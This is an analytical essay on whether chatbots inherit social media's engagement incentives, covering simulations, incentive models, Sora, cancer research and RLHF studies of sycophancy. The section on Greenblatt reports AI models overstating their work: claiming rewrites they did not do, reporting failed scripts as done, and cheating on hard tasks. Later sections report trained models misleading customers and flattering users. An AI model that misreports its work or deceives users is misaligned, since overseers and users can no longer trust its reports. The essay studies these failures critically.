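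Those scores are respectable for a free service that answers in seconds, but they come from a task in which the user has asked for a fact-check, often of somebody else's post. A person who asks whether her own business plan is any good is in a different position, because she has a stake in the answer and nobody else is reading it.

### The Financial Times simulation

The most ambitious evidence comes from Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026), which examined whether chatbots push people towards the political extremes or away from them. According to Hvylya, Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had each chatbot discuss every topic several times with simulated users. In half of the conversations the chatbot knew nothing about the user's politics, and in the other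 half the user had a persona based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched users to chatbots with the help of YouGov polling on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

Every chatbot he tested moved people away from the extremes on average. Grok moved them towards the centre-right, so most users shifted slightly rightward while hardline conservatives became more moderate. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left, so most users shifted slightly leftward while those on the hard left became more moderate. He reports that this held even when the chatbot knew the user's leanings, and after he accounted for sycophancy.

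No human being changed their mind in this study, and the size of the changes seems to have been assumed. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who attacked the column in UnHerd (2026), says that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average, with 80% for the user's original position and 20% for the chatbot's answer. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), suppose that a chatbot's answer comes out at 6. A centrist at 5 moves to

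0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2

and a hardliner at 10 moves to

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2

This is the pattern he reports for Grok. If Rosen-Birch has the method right, the formula will produce it for any chatbot whose answers are slightly right of centre. Even a chatbot that flattered the hardliner by answering with a 9 would move him to 9.8 and count as a moderating influence, because under the formula he becomes more extreme only if the chatbot's answers are more extreme than his own views.

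Rosen-Birch also objects to the 20% figure. Burn-Murdoch based it on a study in *Science* that, according to Rosen-Birch, tested models meant to persuade people, and the study doesn't support a shift of that size in ordinary conversations. Rosen-Birch goes too far when he says the column ignored sycophancy altogether, because half of the simulated users had personas, though a persona in a simulated chat is a mild test of sycophancy. Matthews says sycophancy is his main reservation about his prediction, and he suspects that it appears mainly after a user has supplied a lot of context.

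The simulation gives some evidence that the chatbots' own answers lie near the centre, even for users with strong views. Whether the truth also lies there depends on the topic, and a survey of policy preferences can't settle that.

### What people ask for and what they keep doing

Dan Shipper objects to Chen that chatbots can act on what people say they want. His objection draws on an old distinction in economics between *stated preferences*, which people express in words, and *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from what people do. A feed depends heavily on revealed preferences, and in its data a pause out of horror looks the same as a pause out of interest.

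Users can tell a chatbot what they want, which is an advantage that comparisons with social media tend to hide. Someone learning Spanish can ask it to correct every mistake and to hold back the translation until she has tried for herself. A company could not learn this by watching her scroll, because in the moment she would probably choose the translation.

But people can also type on impulse. Chen stated a preference each time he asked for another version of his email, and he still regretted the time this took. A chatbot would have served him better by acting on what he would have said, if asked beforehand, about how much time the email deserved.

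Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have built a model of this conflict. In their model, users have two minds, one impulsive and one that looks ahead, and the platform can observe only what users do. In the most relevant version, the platform wants to maximise the benefit to its users but fails because it treats engagement as a sign of benefit.

A much simplified version, adapted to chatbots, shows how this happens. Suppose that a conversation contains five useful messages. Each of them is worth 3 to the user and costs her 1 in time, so together they leave her 10 better off. After the fifth message there is nothing more to gain, and her forward-looking mind would stop. But each time she could stop, there is a probability *p* that impulse wins and she sends another message, which costs 1 and brings her nothing. The expected number of these extra messages is p/(1 − p), so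 her expected net benefit is

10 − p/(1 − p)

| Pull of the product (*p*) | Expected messages | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 24 | −9 |

In each successive row of the table, conversations are longer and the user gets less out of them. In the last row, she would be better off never starting. If she can foresee this, she deletes the app, and engagement drops from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and his co-authors find the same pattern in their full model, where changes to a platform can steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit.

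Longer conversations can also be a good sign. A better chatbot might offer nine useful messages and have no pull, which would leave the user 18 better off. The chatbot with p = 0.8 leaves the user only 6 better off, but a product manager's dashboard would show nine messages for both, so she couldn't tell them apart.

The company's incentives depend on how it charges. With a flat monthly fee, it earns nothing extra from messages six to nine and has to pay for the computing power to answer them. It would rather she stopped at five, as long as she renews. Suppose the fee works out at 5 per conversation. She would cancel a chatbot with p = 0.9, because it leaves her only 1 better off before she pays. She would keep one with p = 0.8, unless a rival offered the same thing without the pull. Easy switching would help her move to that rival, provided that she compares the two in a reflective moment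 and has some idea of where her time goes.

If the company sells advertising instead, each message is another chance to show an advert, so it prefers 14 messages to five. Its interests then run against hers, up to the point where she quits. So people who say that chatbots face different incentives from social media are right about subscriptions, at least in this example. But a company that charges a flat fee and means well can still misread its own data if it takes long conversations as proof that its users are happy.

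Business customers are in a better position than individuals because the person who signs the contract usually isn't the one using the AI, and a firm can check whether its staff finish their work sooner. This supports Kotran's emphasis on professional users, though for a slightly different reason from the one he gives.

### The users who don't pay

Williams claims only that chatbots will have a technocratising effect "at the margin". According to Hvylya, he believes that most people pay little attention to politics, and that communication technologies matter less than deeper political and economic forces. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media. In a later conversation with Yascha Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, he said that there was enormous uncertainty about AI at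 almost every level, and that nobody could work out its effect on the information environment without considering the companies' business models.

His argument is weakest when applied to those business models. Kotran notes that OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Not all of them are lawyers, and people who use a free version are not the customers whose money is supposed to keep the models accurate. If advertisers pay for the free version, its users' attention is part of what the company sells, as it is on Facebook. The Noahpinion reader who praised paid subscriptions expected the free versions to get worse.

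Levitz concedes much of this in Vox. He writes that some AI companies plan to sell advertising, though he thinks their core aim is still to build models that do economically useful work. He worries most that a company losing the competition for business customers might turn to consumers instead and make its model as sycophantic as possible, using the methods that worked for YouTube and Facebook. How likely this is depends partly on how much of each company's revenue comes from businesses.

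Kotran could answer that free users benefit from the same underlying model. Once a company has paid to make it accurate for banks, it has little reason to make it less accurate for everyone else, and a good free version is also the best advertisement for the paid one. This is convincing up to a point, because free users also get the model's knowledge of subjects such as drug interactions or case law.

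The fact-checking study hints that the benefit may be incomplete. Renault and colleagues also tested Grok through its API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own products. This version agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the Grok that replied to people on X, and its rate of agreement was not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. The company was therefore offering developers a more reliable fact-checker than it gave the public. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as a different version of the model or the need to keep replies short on X, and one chatbot is a small sample. But it shows that accuracy doesn't automatically carry over from one product to the next.

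A company can also be accurate and still waste people's time. The chatbot that offered Chen "one weird trick" for staying warm in Tokyo may have answered his question well. A customer who pays for correct answers has much less reason to complain about a teaser at the end of a correct answer than about a wrong answer.

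## Two further replies: popular products fund research, and the larger danger lies elsewhere

Someone can agree with Edwin Chen that AI companies sometimes design products to capture attention and still think he is worried about the wrong thing. Revenue from those products may fund research. Or a model that does careless work for a bank, and hides it well, may be more dangerous than one that flatters people at home.

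### Tabloids and newspapers

The clearest case of an AI company building for attention is Sora, a video app that OpenAI launched in autumn 2025. Users could make short videos, put themselves and their friends in them, and share them in a feed. Chen told Lenny's Podcast that he often thinks about which companies would build Sora and which wouldn't, because the answer may show what future each wants. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, offered the best defence he could think of, saying that Sora is fun, people want it, the videos might provide useful training data, and the revenue would help OpenAI build better models.

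Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has argued that popular products can help fund research. In a post on X quoted in Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*, he wrote that the company mostly needs capital to build "AI that can do science" and that almost all of its research effort goes into AGI. He added that it was also nice to make people smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push* (2025), some former employees similarly argue that ChatGPT can, in theory, fund research and spread the technology widely.

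Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's video app with a warning Altman had given a month earlier, that without more computing power the company might have to choose between curing cancer and teaching children. That computing power was now being used to produce fake clips of Altman shoplifting computer chips from a Target store.

OpenAI could say that the videos were research too. Its announcement of *Sora 2*, the model behind the app, presents the model as progress towards simulating the physical world. In earlier models, the ball from a missed basketball shot might teleport into the hoop, whereas in the new one it bounces off the backboard. If such a simulator turns out to be useful elsewhere, the work could be worthwhile even if the app never made money. But that would justify building the model without justifying the social feed on top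 of it.

Chen asked Rachitsky in reply whether you would sell tabloids to fund some other newspaper. He said you might if you didn't care how you reached your goal. But the tabloids could do harm of their own, undermine your long-term goals, and distract you from more important things.

Altman considered the first of these risks in *Sora 2*, his post about the launch. He admitted that such a service could become addictive and worried about "an RL-optimized slop feed" (RL is reinforcement learning). He promised that OpenAI would change or close the app unless most users, looking back over six months, felt that Sora had made their lives better. That would mean judging the app by users' considered satisfaction instead of their engagement. He also wrote that if someone truly wants to "doom scroll and be angry", Sora will help with that.

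### What a subsidy has to do

A popular product funds research only if it makes a profit and the profit reaches the researchers. The product also must not change the organisation so much that the research suffers.

Sora's supporters could not assume that it would make a profit. "We are going to have to somehow make money for video generation," Altman wrote soon after the launch, in a blog post that Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* quotes. In another press report, *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*, he said that profit on Sora was not among his top ten concerns, although OpenAI would have to be very profitable someday.

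Even a profitable product may not help research if chips are scarce. Suppose a video app earns $15 million a month and costs $10 million to run, nearly all of it for computing power. If the company can rent more chips whenever it likes, the app leaves $5 million a month for research. But Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the leading AI companies are short of processing power. If there are no more chips to rent, the app takes nearly $10 million worth of computing power a month away from researchers, and they can't yet use the $5 million profit to replace it. They could spend the money on hiring or on a data centre that opens in a few years, but in the meantime they would probably prefer to have the chips.

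A product that loses money can still help to pay for research if its popularity attracts investors. Young AI companies may work more like this than like a tabloid with healthy sales. But investors who have paid for growth will want more of it, which makes it harder to keep the product from taking priority over the research.

The second condition, that the money reaches research, depends on what counts as research. Altman's statement about "research effort" leaves out the chips and staff that keep the products running. He also counts work on AGI as work on science, which is right only if AGI then does the science.

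Chen's tabloid reply concerns the third condition, and it works even if selling tabloids changes the organisation only slightly. Suppose a product raises a research budget from 100 to 110, but the researchers then spend part of their time on the product, for example by improving its feed. If that part exceeds one eleventh, or about 9%, less work goes into science than before the subsidy.

A publisher can reduce this risk by keeping its tabloid and its newspaper separate. Sora was fairly separate, with its own app and video model. ChatGPT is a harder case because it earns money with the same kind of model that OpenAI hopes will do science. If the company trains a model to please its users, the same habits may appear when a scientist uses it. So as a source of research funding, ChatGPT should probably worry Chen more than Sora, even though Sora attracted the ridicule.

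### Looking right at work

All of this assumes that the serious work is sound and only the entertainment is suspect. People who trust the market assume something similar when they say that lawyers and bankers will pay for accuracy. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He writes that current models engage in *apparent-success-seeking*, which means they try to look as if they have done a task well, possibly at the expense of doing it.

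Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't add the interruptions or test anything, and the existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, it described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the rewrite, it said it hadn't.

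Another time, a script for setting up new machines failed with error messages, but the model reported that the job was done. On some sets of very hard tasks, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

Greenblatt suspects the models have picked up a jumble of habits that scored well in training, rather than that they are plotting anything. He puts most of the blame on how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. Chen described this kind of grading on Lenny's Podcast. A financial analyst designs an exercise in which a model fills in a spreadsheet and is rewarded if cell B22 contains the correct profit figure. Chen warned that a model might fail 50 times and then get the right number by luck, or reach it by a trick, and that developers who look only at the final answer will miss this.

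Such grading can train a model to overstate what it has done. For example, suppose the model can't finish the hard part of a task. If it admits this, the grader gives it a score of 0.3 for the rest. If it claims to have finished, it gets 1 when the grader believes it and 0 when the grader catches it. Claiming success therefore earns a higher average score whenever the grader believes more than 30% of false claims, so even a grader who catches two thirds of them trains the model to make them.

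Developers could change the scoring so that a false claim loses a full point when the grader catches it. If the grader believes a fraction *q* of false claims, a false claim then scores *q* − (1 − *q*) on average, which is less than 0.3 as long as *q* is below 0.65. The grader therefore has to catch only a little over a third of false claims. That is a real improvement, but a grader may catch hardly any in a research plan or a legal strategy on which experts disagree.

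Selling to businesses instead of consumers doesn't solve the problem, because businesses also punish only the errors they discover, and a bank may never learn that a market analysis skipped the hardest question. Greenblatt has the impression that, where work is hard to check, models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing it well.

A customer could ask a second model to review the first one's work. Greenblatt does this and says it helps, particularly when he tells the reviewer what kind of cheating to look for. But reviewers sometimes accept the first model's misleading write-up. In the areas where he had the most trouble, a combination of special instructions and extra checks solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another, and he had to design them himself for each problem.

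This is one expert's experience, and his use of the models is unusual because he often leaves them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects much less trouble in ordinary programming under close supervision. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, oversells its work less. Some of the failures may also simply reflect a lack of ability, since a model that misunderstands a requirement and one that quietly drops it can produce the same result. The rewritten program is harder to explain that way, because the model could list what was missing as soon as he asked.

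Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to do some good. He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost completely gone. But he thinks something similar will very likely persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

Much of this fits Chen's wider complaint about bad targets. But Greenblatt suspects that older models such as GPT-4o encouraged people's delusions mostly by going along with the user's mood, which he considers a largely separate problem. A developer could therefore stop its chatbot from flattering users and still have a model that exaggerates its own work.

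### When faster research is the problem

Greenblatt is more afraid of what will happen once AI systems do most of the research on AI. He says the current plan for dealing with dangerous AI depends on automating much of safety research, probably in a great hurry, and then handing it over almost entirely to AI systems. Safety research is hard to judge, so models that make poor work look good would do particularly badly at it. Research that makes models more capable is often easier to score, so it would speed up more than safety research. If AI systems then improved their own software very quickly, people would have little time to discover that the safety work was poor.

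For this reason he thinks that faster progress in AI capabilities is bad, and that making AI companies more commercially successful is generally bad too. He would leave everyday sloppiness in programming to the companies, which have their own reasons to fix it. He thinks people who care about safety should concentrate on getting models to do honest work on the most confusing research questions. He doesn't compare these problems with chatbot flattery, but someone with his views would presumably treat flattery as a low priority.

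If popular products really do pay for faster AI research, Greenblatt's view makes that a reason to worry about them rather than a point in Sora's favour. Altman said that OpenAI closed Sora because it had to concentrate its computing power on the "next generation of automated researchers and companies", as quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. That gives Chen some reason to welcome the decision and Greenblatt some reason to dread it. One could even conclude that an unprofitable video app is good for the world because it uses up chips, though Greenblatt doesn't say so.

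All this depends on how soon AI can take over research and how quickly AI would advance after that. Greenblatt's post mostly assumes answers to these questions because its subject is how models behave now. Someone who expects automation to be slow and patchy has more reason to worry about the chatbots people already use every day.

### What holds up a cure for cancer

Chen and Altman disagree about Sora, but both talk as if AI companies could produce cures by spending enough money and effort on the right kind of AI. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the risks of advanced AI, doubts that medicine works this way.

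Javorsky (2026), in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, argues that a lack of intelligence is not the main obstacle to new treatments. By some estimates, medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed flat for decades. The five-year survival rate for oesophageal cancer, which killed her father, was 20% when she first looked it up, and 14 years later it was 21.9%.

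The doubling rate is weak support for her conclusion, because such estimates count only what people write down, and a thousand minor papers may contain less insight than one good idea. The flat line shows that more publications haven't produced more drugs, but it isn't evidence of what a much better understanding of cancer would do.

Her account of the specific obstacles is more convincing. One is a lack of shared data. As she told the Center for Humane Technology in April 2026, AlphaFold succeeded because scientists around the world had spent decades filling a public database with the sequences and structures of proteins. Cancer researchers have nothing comparable, and the United States doesn't even have a national collection of cancer genetics and scans that they can all use. Another is that mice are poor stand-ins for people. She said that more than 90% of the treatments that work in mice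 do nothing for humans.

Even a perfectly designed drug would face other obstacles. A new antibiotic can do well in trials and still fail commercially, because doctors save it for infections that nothing else can treat and each patient takes it only briefly. The company may then decide that approval isn't worth paying for. A more intelligent model could design a better antibiotic, but it would be no more profitable, for the same reasons.

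Trials also take time. People who catch covid usually show symptoms within 7 to 10 days, so researchers can soon see whether a vaccine works. In cancer trials, they may have to follow patients for five or six years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, speculated in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take about a year once AI gets better at designing drugs. Patel had pointed out that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Teslo criticises this exchange in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* and says a lack of intelligence is rarely the most important barrier.

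Amodei and his critics may both be partly right, because AI could reduce the number of trials needed without shortening each one. If one drug in ten succeeds, a company needs ten trials on average to find one that works. If AI raises the success rate to three in ten, the average falls to about 3.3. That would save a lot of money and require fewer patients, whom Javorsky describes as a scarce resource that nobody can scale up. But a trial that measures five-year survival would still take five years.

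Researchers could shorten it if they found an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that reliably predicts who will survive. Javorsky hopes AI will help find such signs. AI would need measurements of many people over a long period, like those of the UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for more than 20 years.

So intelligence does seem to be one of the shortages. In *F cancer*, a response to the essay, Marcus agrees with Javorsky that companies need to change how they develop and test drugs, but adds that beating cancer will also take deeper forms of AI that can reason better about chemistry, physics and biology. Javorsky goes too far when she writes that intelligence was "definitely not the bottleneck", because her own examples of useful AI, such as tools that predict whether a drug will be toxic, supply some of the intelligence that was missing.

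Her argument also applies more to some of the neglected goals on Chen's list than to others. She accepts that AI can speed up mathematics and physics, where the basic rules are known, so a researcher who stopped working on engagement might contribute quite directly to understanding the universe. The same researcher would probably do less for cancer patients, who may gain more from someone who collects data or reforms how companies pay for trials.

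Javorsky also objects to where the money goes, but her objection has little to do with engagement. She compares the $7.2 billion budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main American funder of basic cancer research, with the $540 billion that she says private investors will spend on the race to superintelligence in 2026. The comparison doesn't show that any of the $540 billion would otherwise have gone to medicine. But if she is right about the obstacles, an AI company could close every product that wastes people's time, use all its chips to build a superintelligence, and still neglect most of what cancer patients need.

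## Whether training on what people like makes models less truthful

Since 2025, several teams have run experiments that bear on Chen's claim that chasing popularity makes chatbots worse. They found that training a model on what people like can make it far less truthful, but doesn't always. Most of the experiments left out something that a company's own training would include.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

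In the café example, a 60% preference for the flattering answer turned an even split into about 98% flattery when the penalty weight, β, was only 0.1. That result depends heavily on the even split. The same 60% preference has very different effects on models that start out flattering less often:

| Flattery before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
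| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 5% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (Their β is the inverse of the penalty, so a larger β means harder training.) The change in sycophancy contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of sycophantic answers at the start. If a model gives nearly the same answer whatever the user believes, this factor is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

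They also show that the average score of flattering answers can be a poor guide to whether training will increase flattery. Suppose a model gives honest answers half the time and flattering ones the other half. Every honest answer scores 1. Nine in ten flattering answers score 0 because raters see through them, but one in ten charms raters and scores 2, so flattering answers average only 0.2. Training with β = 1 reduces flattery from 50% of answers to about 38%. Training harder, with β = 0.1, raises it to more than 99.9%, almost all of it the kind that scores 2. Training increases flattery once β is below about 0.46. A developer who saw flattery fall after light training could therefore be badly wrong about the effect of harder training.

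The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and real training stops short of the optimum, so 98% is not a forecast for any commercial model. The effect on truthfulness depends on which answers earn higher rewards in practice.

### What reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and either added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

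The reward therefore favoured the correction on the other 60–70%. The researchers next had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Across all the questions, the model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

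These figures cover only questions in which the user is mistaken, and most questions people ask a chatbot don't contain a mistake. The answers were also written to specification, so a real model might seldom produce the ones that agree with the user's mistake. Still, favouring a known falsehood on a third of such questions is a serious defect in a reward, because these users most need a correction.

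In an earlier study that Shapira and colleagues cite, Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after the researchers had allowed for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may favour a false answer because they find agreement kinder, or because they share the user's mistake and so think the answer is accurate. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes account for much of the effect, flattery should be worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button. They did not test this.

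### When the customer can't check

The largest effects come from an experiment in which users could not check what the AI told them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated an online shop where customers could see only the prices and asked an AI assistant for a product with some feature, such as a high screen resolution. The assistant had a table of features. For the cheapest product, the researchers listed the feature as present, listed it as absent, or left the entry blank. They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction.

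| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was there, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in the test, so about 73% of the assistant's positive claims had support in its table before training, and about 39% did afterwards. Meanwhile, satisfaction rose, and more than 80% of answers got the highest rating.

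Liang and colleagues also asked whether the training had confused the model about the facts or had only changed what it told customers. They tested it on the same facts with multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each option. Then they calculated a Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as talk that is indifferent to truth. The index is 1 minus the size of the correlation between those probabilities and what the model claims. An honest model scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because a liar's claims also depend on the facts. After RLHF, the model could still pick out the truth in a multiple-choice test, but what it told customers depended less on that truth, and the index rose by about 0.29.

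The training also changed how the assistant misled people. *Paltering* means saying something true in order to mislead, as when a salesman praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. Paltering became much more common, and the customer loss associated with it nearly doubled. Fact-checking may not catch it, because every sentence of a paltering answer may be true.

There are several good objections to this evidence. The researchers trained only small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which were already old by 2025. They trained for satisfaction, whereas OpenAI has described a mixture of rewards that includes correctness. The shop also gave the model an unusually strong incentive to mislead. Misleading language of various kinds rose by about 27–58% there, but by only 8–10% in a broader set of advice scenarios and 4–10% on political questions. An AI judge labelled the responses.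 It matched the majority of human judges 70–90% of the time, but the humans agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict.

The effect may have been so large because the shop's customers gave their ratings before they could discover whether the product had the feature, so a false promise was rated as highly as a true one. *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, tested what happens when the ratings come later. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell. The researchers then simulated the consequences of each purchase and collected the rating afterwards. Models trained this way served customers better and told them when a product lacked what they wanted.

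### What a simulated audience rewards

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, the most quoted result in this debate. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

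The table gives the share of messages that an AI checker flagged, before and after training with the second method.

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
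| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The 188.6% in the last row is the increase in Qwen's disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 flagged posts in a test on 1,024 articles. Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9% under the same training, although its posts also became more popular. Even after training, Qwen produced less disinformation than Llama.

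The flagged posts vary in seriousness. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. A news agency would correct this error, but most people mean something worse by disinformation.

The "7.5% more engagement" means that the trained Qwen won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained version, 7.5 points above an even split. The experiment measured approval, not whether people scrolled, stayed longer or came back. The headline figures for sales and elections are also harder to interpret than they seem, because each pairs a gain in popularity from one trained model with a rise in harm from another.

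GPT-4o-mini played every member of the audience, each based on a short biography. A simulated reader who sees two posts can't look up the death toll, remember a broken promise or return a phone case that isn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications. GPT-4o-mini may also have favoured writing that resembles its own. When the researchers replaced the biographies with profiles of age, sex, education and income, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

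The researchers checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That was close to its success rate with the simulated audience, so the training did make the descriptions more appealing to people. But false claims may not be the reason, since they appeared in fewer than 3% of Llama's pitches. A model could win more sales through livelier writing while also making a few more errors.

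### Advice that takes the user's side

The best evidence about real people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first found that 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

The gaps between the models and people seem to be in percentage points rather than ratios, because one of the human baselines was zero. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that they had. The models took the user's side in 51% of these. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful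 actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. These rates exclude answers that neither endorsed nor criticised the action, which were the majority on ordinary advice.

Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid raters instead of Reddit as the baseline, which helps answer the objection that Reddit is not the authority on right and wrong. The ELEPHANT benchmark, another test of this kind of flattery, avoids the objection better by giving models both sides of a moral conflict. According to *When the market asks no price*, the models told both sides they were right in 48% of cases, which no moral standard explains.

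Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot took their side were about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

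People gave higher ratings to the answers that distorted their judgement, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn to prefer such answers. But nobody trained a model in these experiments, so they support only part of the claim that training on ratings makes models less truthful. The experiments also compared a chatbot that validated people with one that disapproved of them, and had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some participants may therefore have rated the validating chatbot higher because they disliked being scolded, not because they liked being flattered. A tactful chatbot that raised the other person's point of view might have been rated higher than either.

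### Warmth and persuasion

A company that avoids flattery might still want its chatbot to be friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether friendliness alone makes models less truthful. They took 3,667 exchanges between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while keeping the content, and trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten exchanges. They asked each model questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

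The warm models made more mistakes, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and it was widest when the user also sounded emotional. All the models did about as well as before on mathematics tests, and all but the smallest did on standard tests of knowledge, so a general loss of ability does not explain the extra mistakes. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold, concise replies, the change in errors ranged from 3 points more to 13 points fewer. The extra mistakes therefore came from the warmth rather than from the training process itself.

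Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) summarised the version later published in *Nature* as showing that warm chatbots were up to 30% less accurate. That is the top of the range, so the average in the earlier version is a better guide to what a typical user would notice.

This result is surprising because the rewritten replies were meant to contain the same information as the originals. The models seem to have learned from the tone to avoid contradicting people, perhaps because warm writing and tactful evasion often go together in human text. However, the researchers rather than users chose warmth, so the experiment bears on Chen's claim only if popularity pushes companies towards warmth. That is plausible, but in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a friendlier tone did not significantly raise people's ratings of quality.

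Developers can also train models to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. As in the other results, accuracy fell when researchers rewarded a model for its effect on the listener, although persuading people is different from pleasing them, and a persuasive model may contradict its user throughout a conversation.

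### Approval is not time spent

Almost all of this evidence concerns approval. Chen often warns about engagement, for which the experiments provide much less evidence. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did. El and Zou counted votes, and Liang and colleagues used ratings.

*Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, reports Moore and colleagues' finding that conversations were longer when chatbots had endorsed users' delusions, ascribed grand significance to things or misrepresented their own abilities. The direction of cause is uncertain. Endorsement may keep people talking, but someone with a delusion may talk for hours anyway, giving the chatbot more chances to endorse it.

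Training for time spent could also do different damage than training for approval. The chatbot that offered Chen "one weird trick" withheld information, which is annoying and might well lower its ratings. An argumentative chatbot might hold people's attention better than a flattering one, as argumentative posts did on Facebook. Flattery can also end a conversation, because a user who hears that her plan is perfect has nothing left to ask. So evidence that training on ratings encourages flattery should not also be counted as evidence about the effects of training for session length.

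### Training that makes models more truthful

RLHF has also improved accuracy, as it did for InstructGPT on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. Raters had the same text, so they could catch anything the model invented. In the simulated shop, the rater could see only the price. Ratings teach a model to be accurate when raters can see its mistakes, but otherwise they teach it to sound accurate. This difference in what raters can check probably explains more of the evidence than any general rule about how popularity affects truthfulness.

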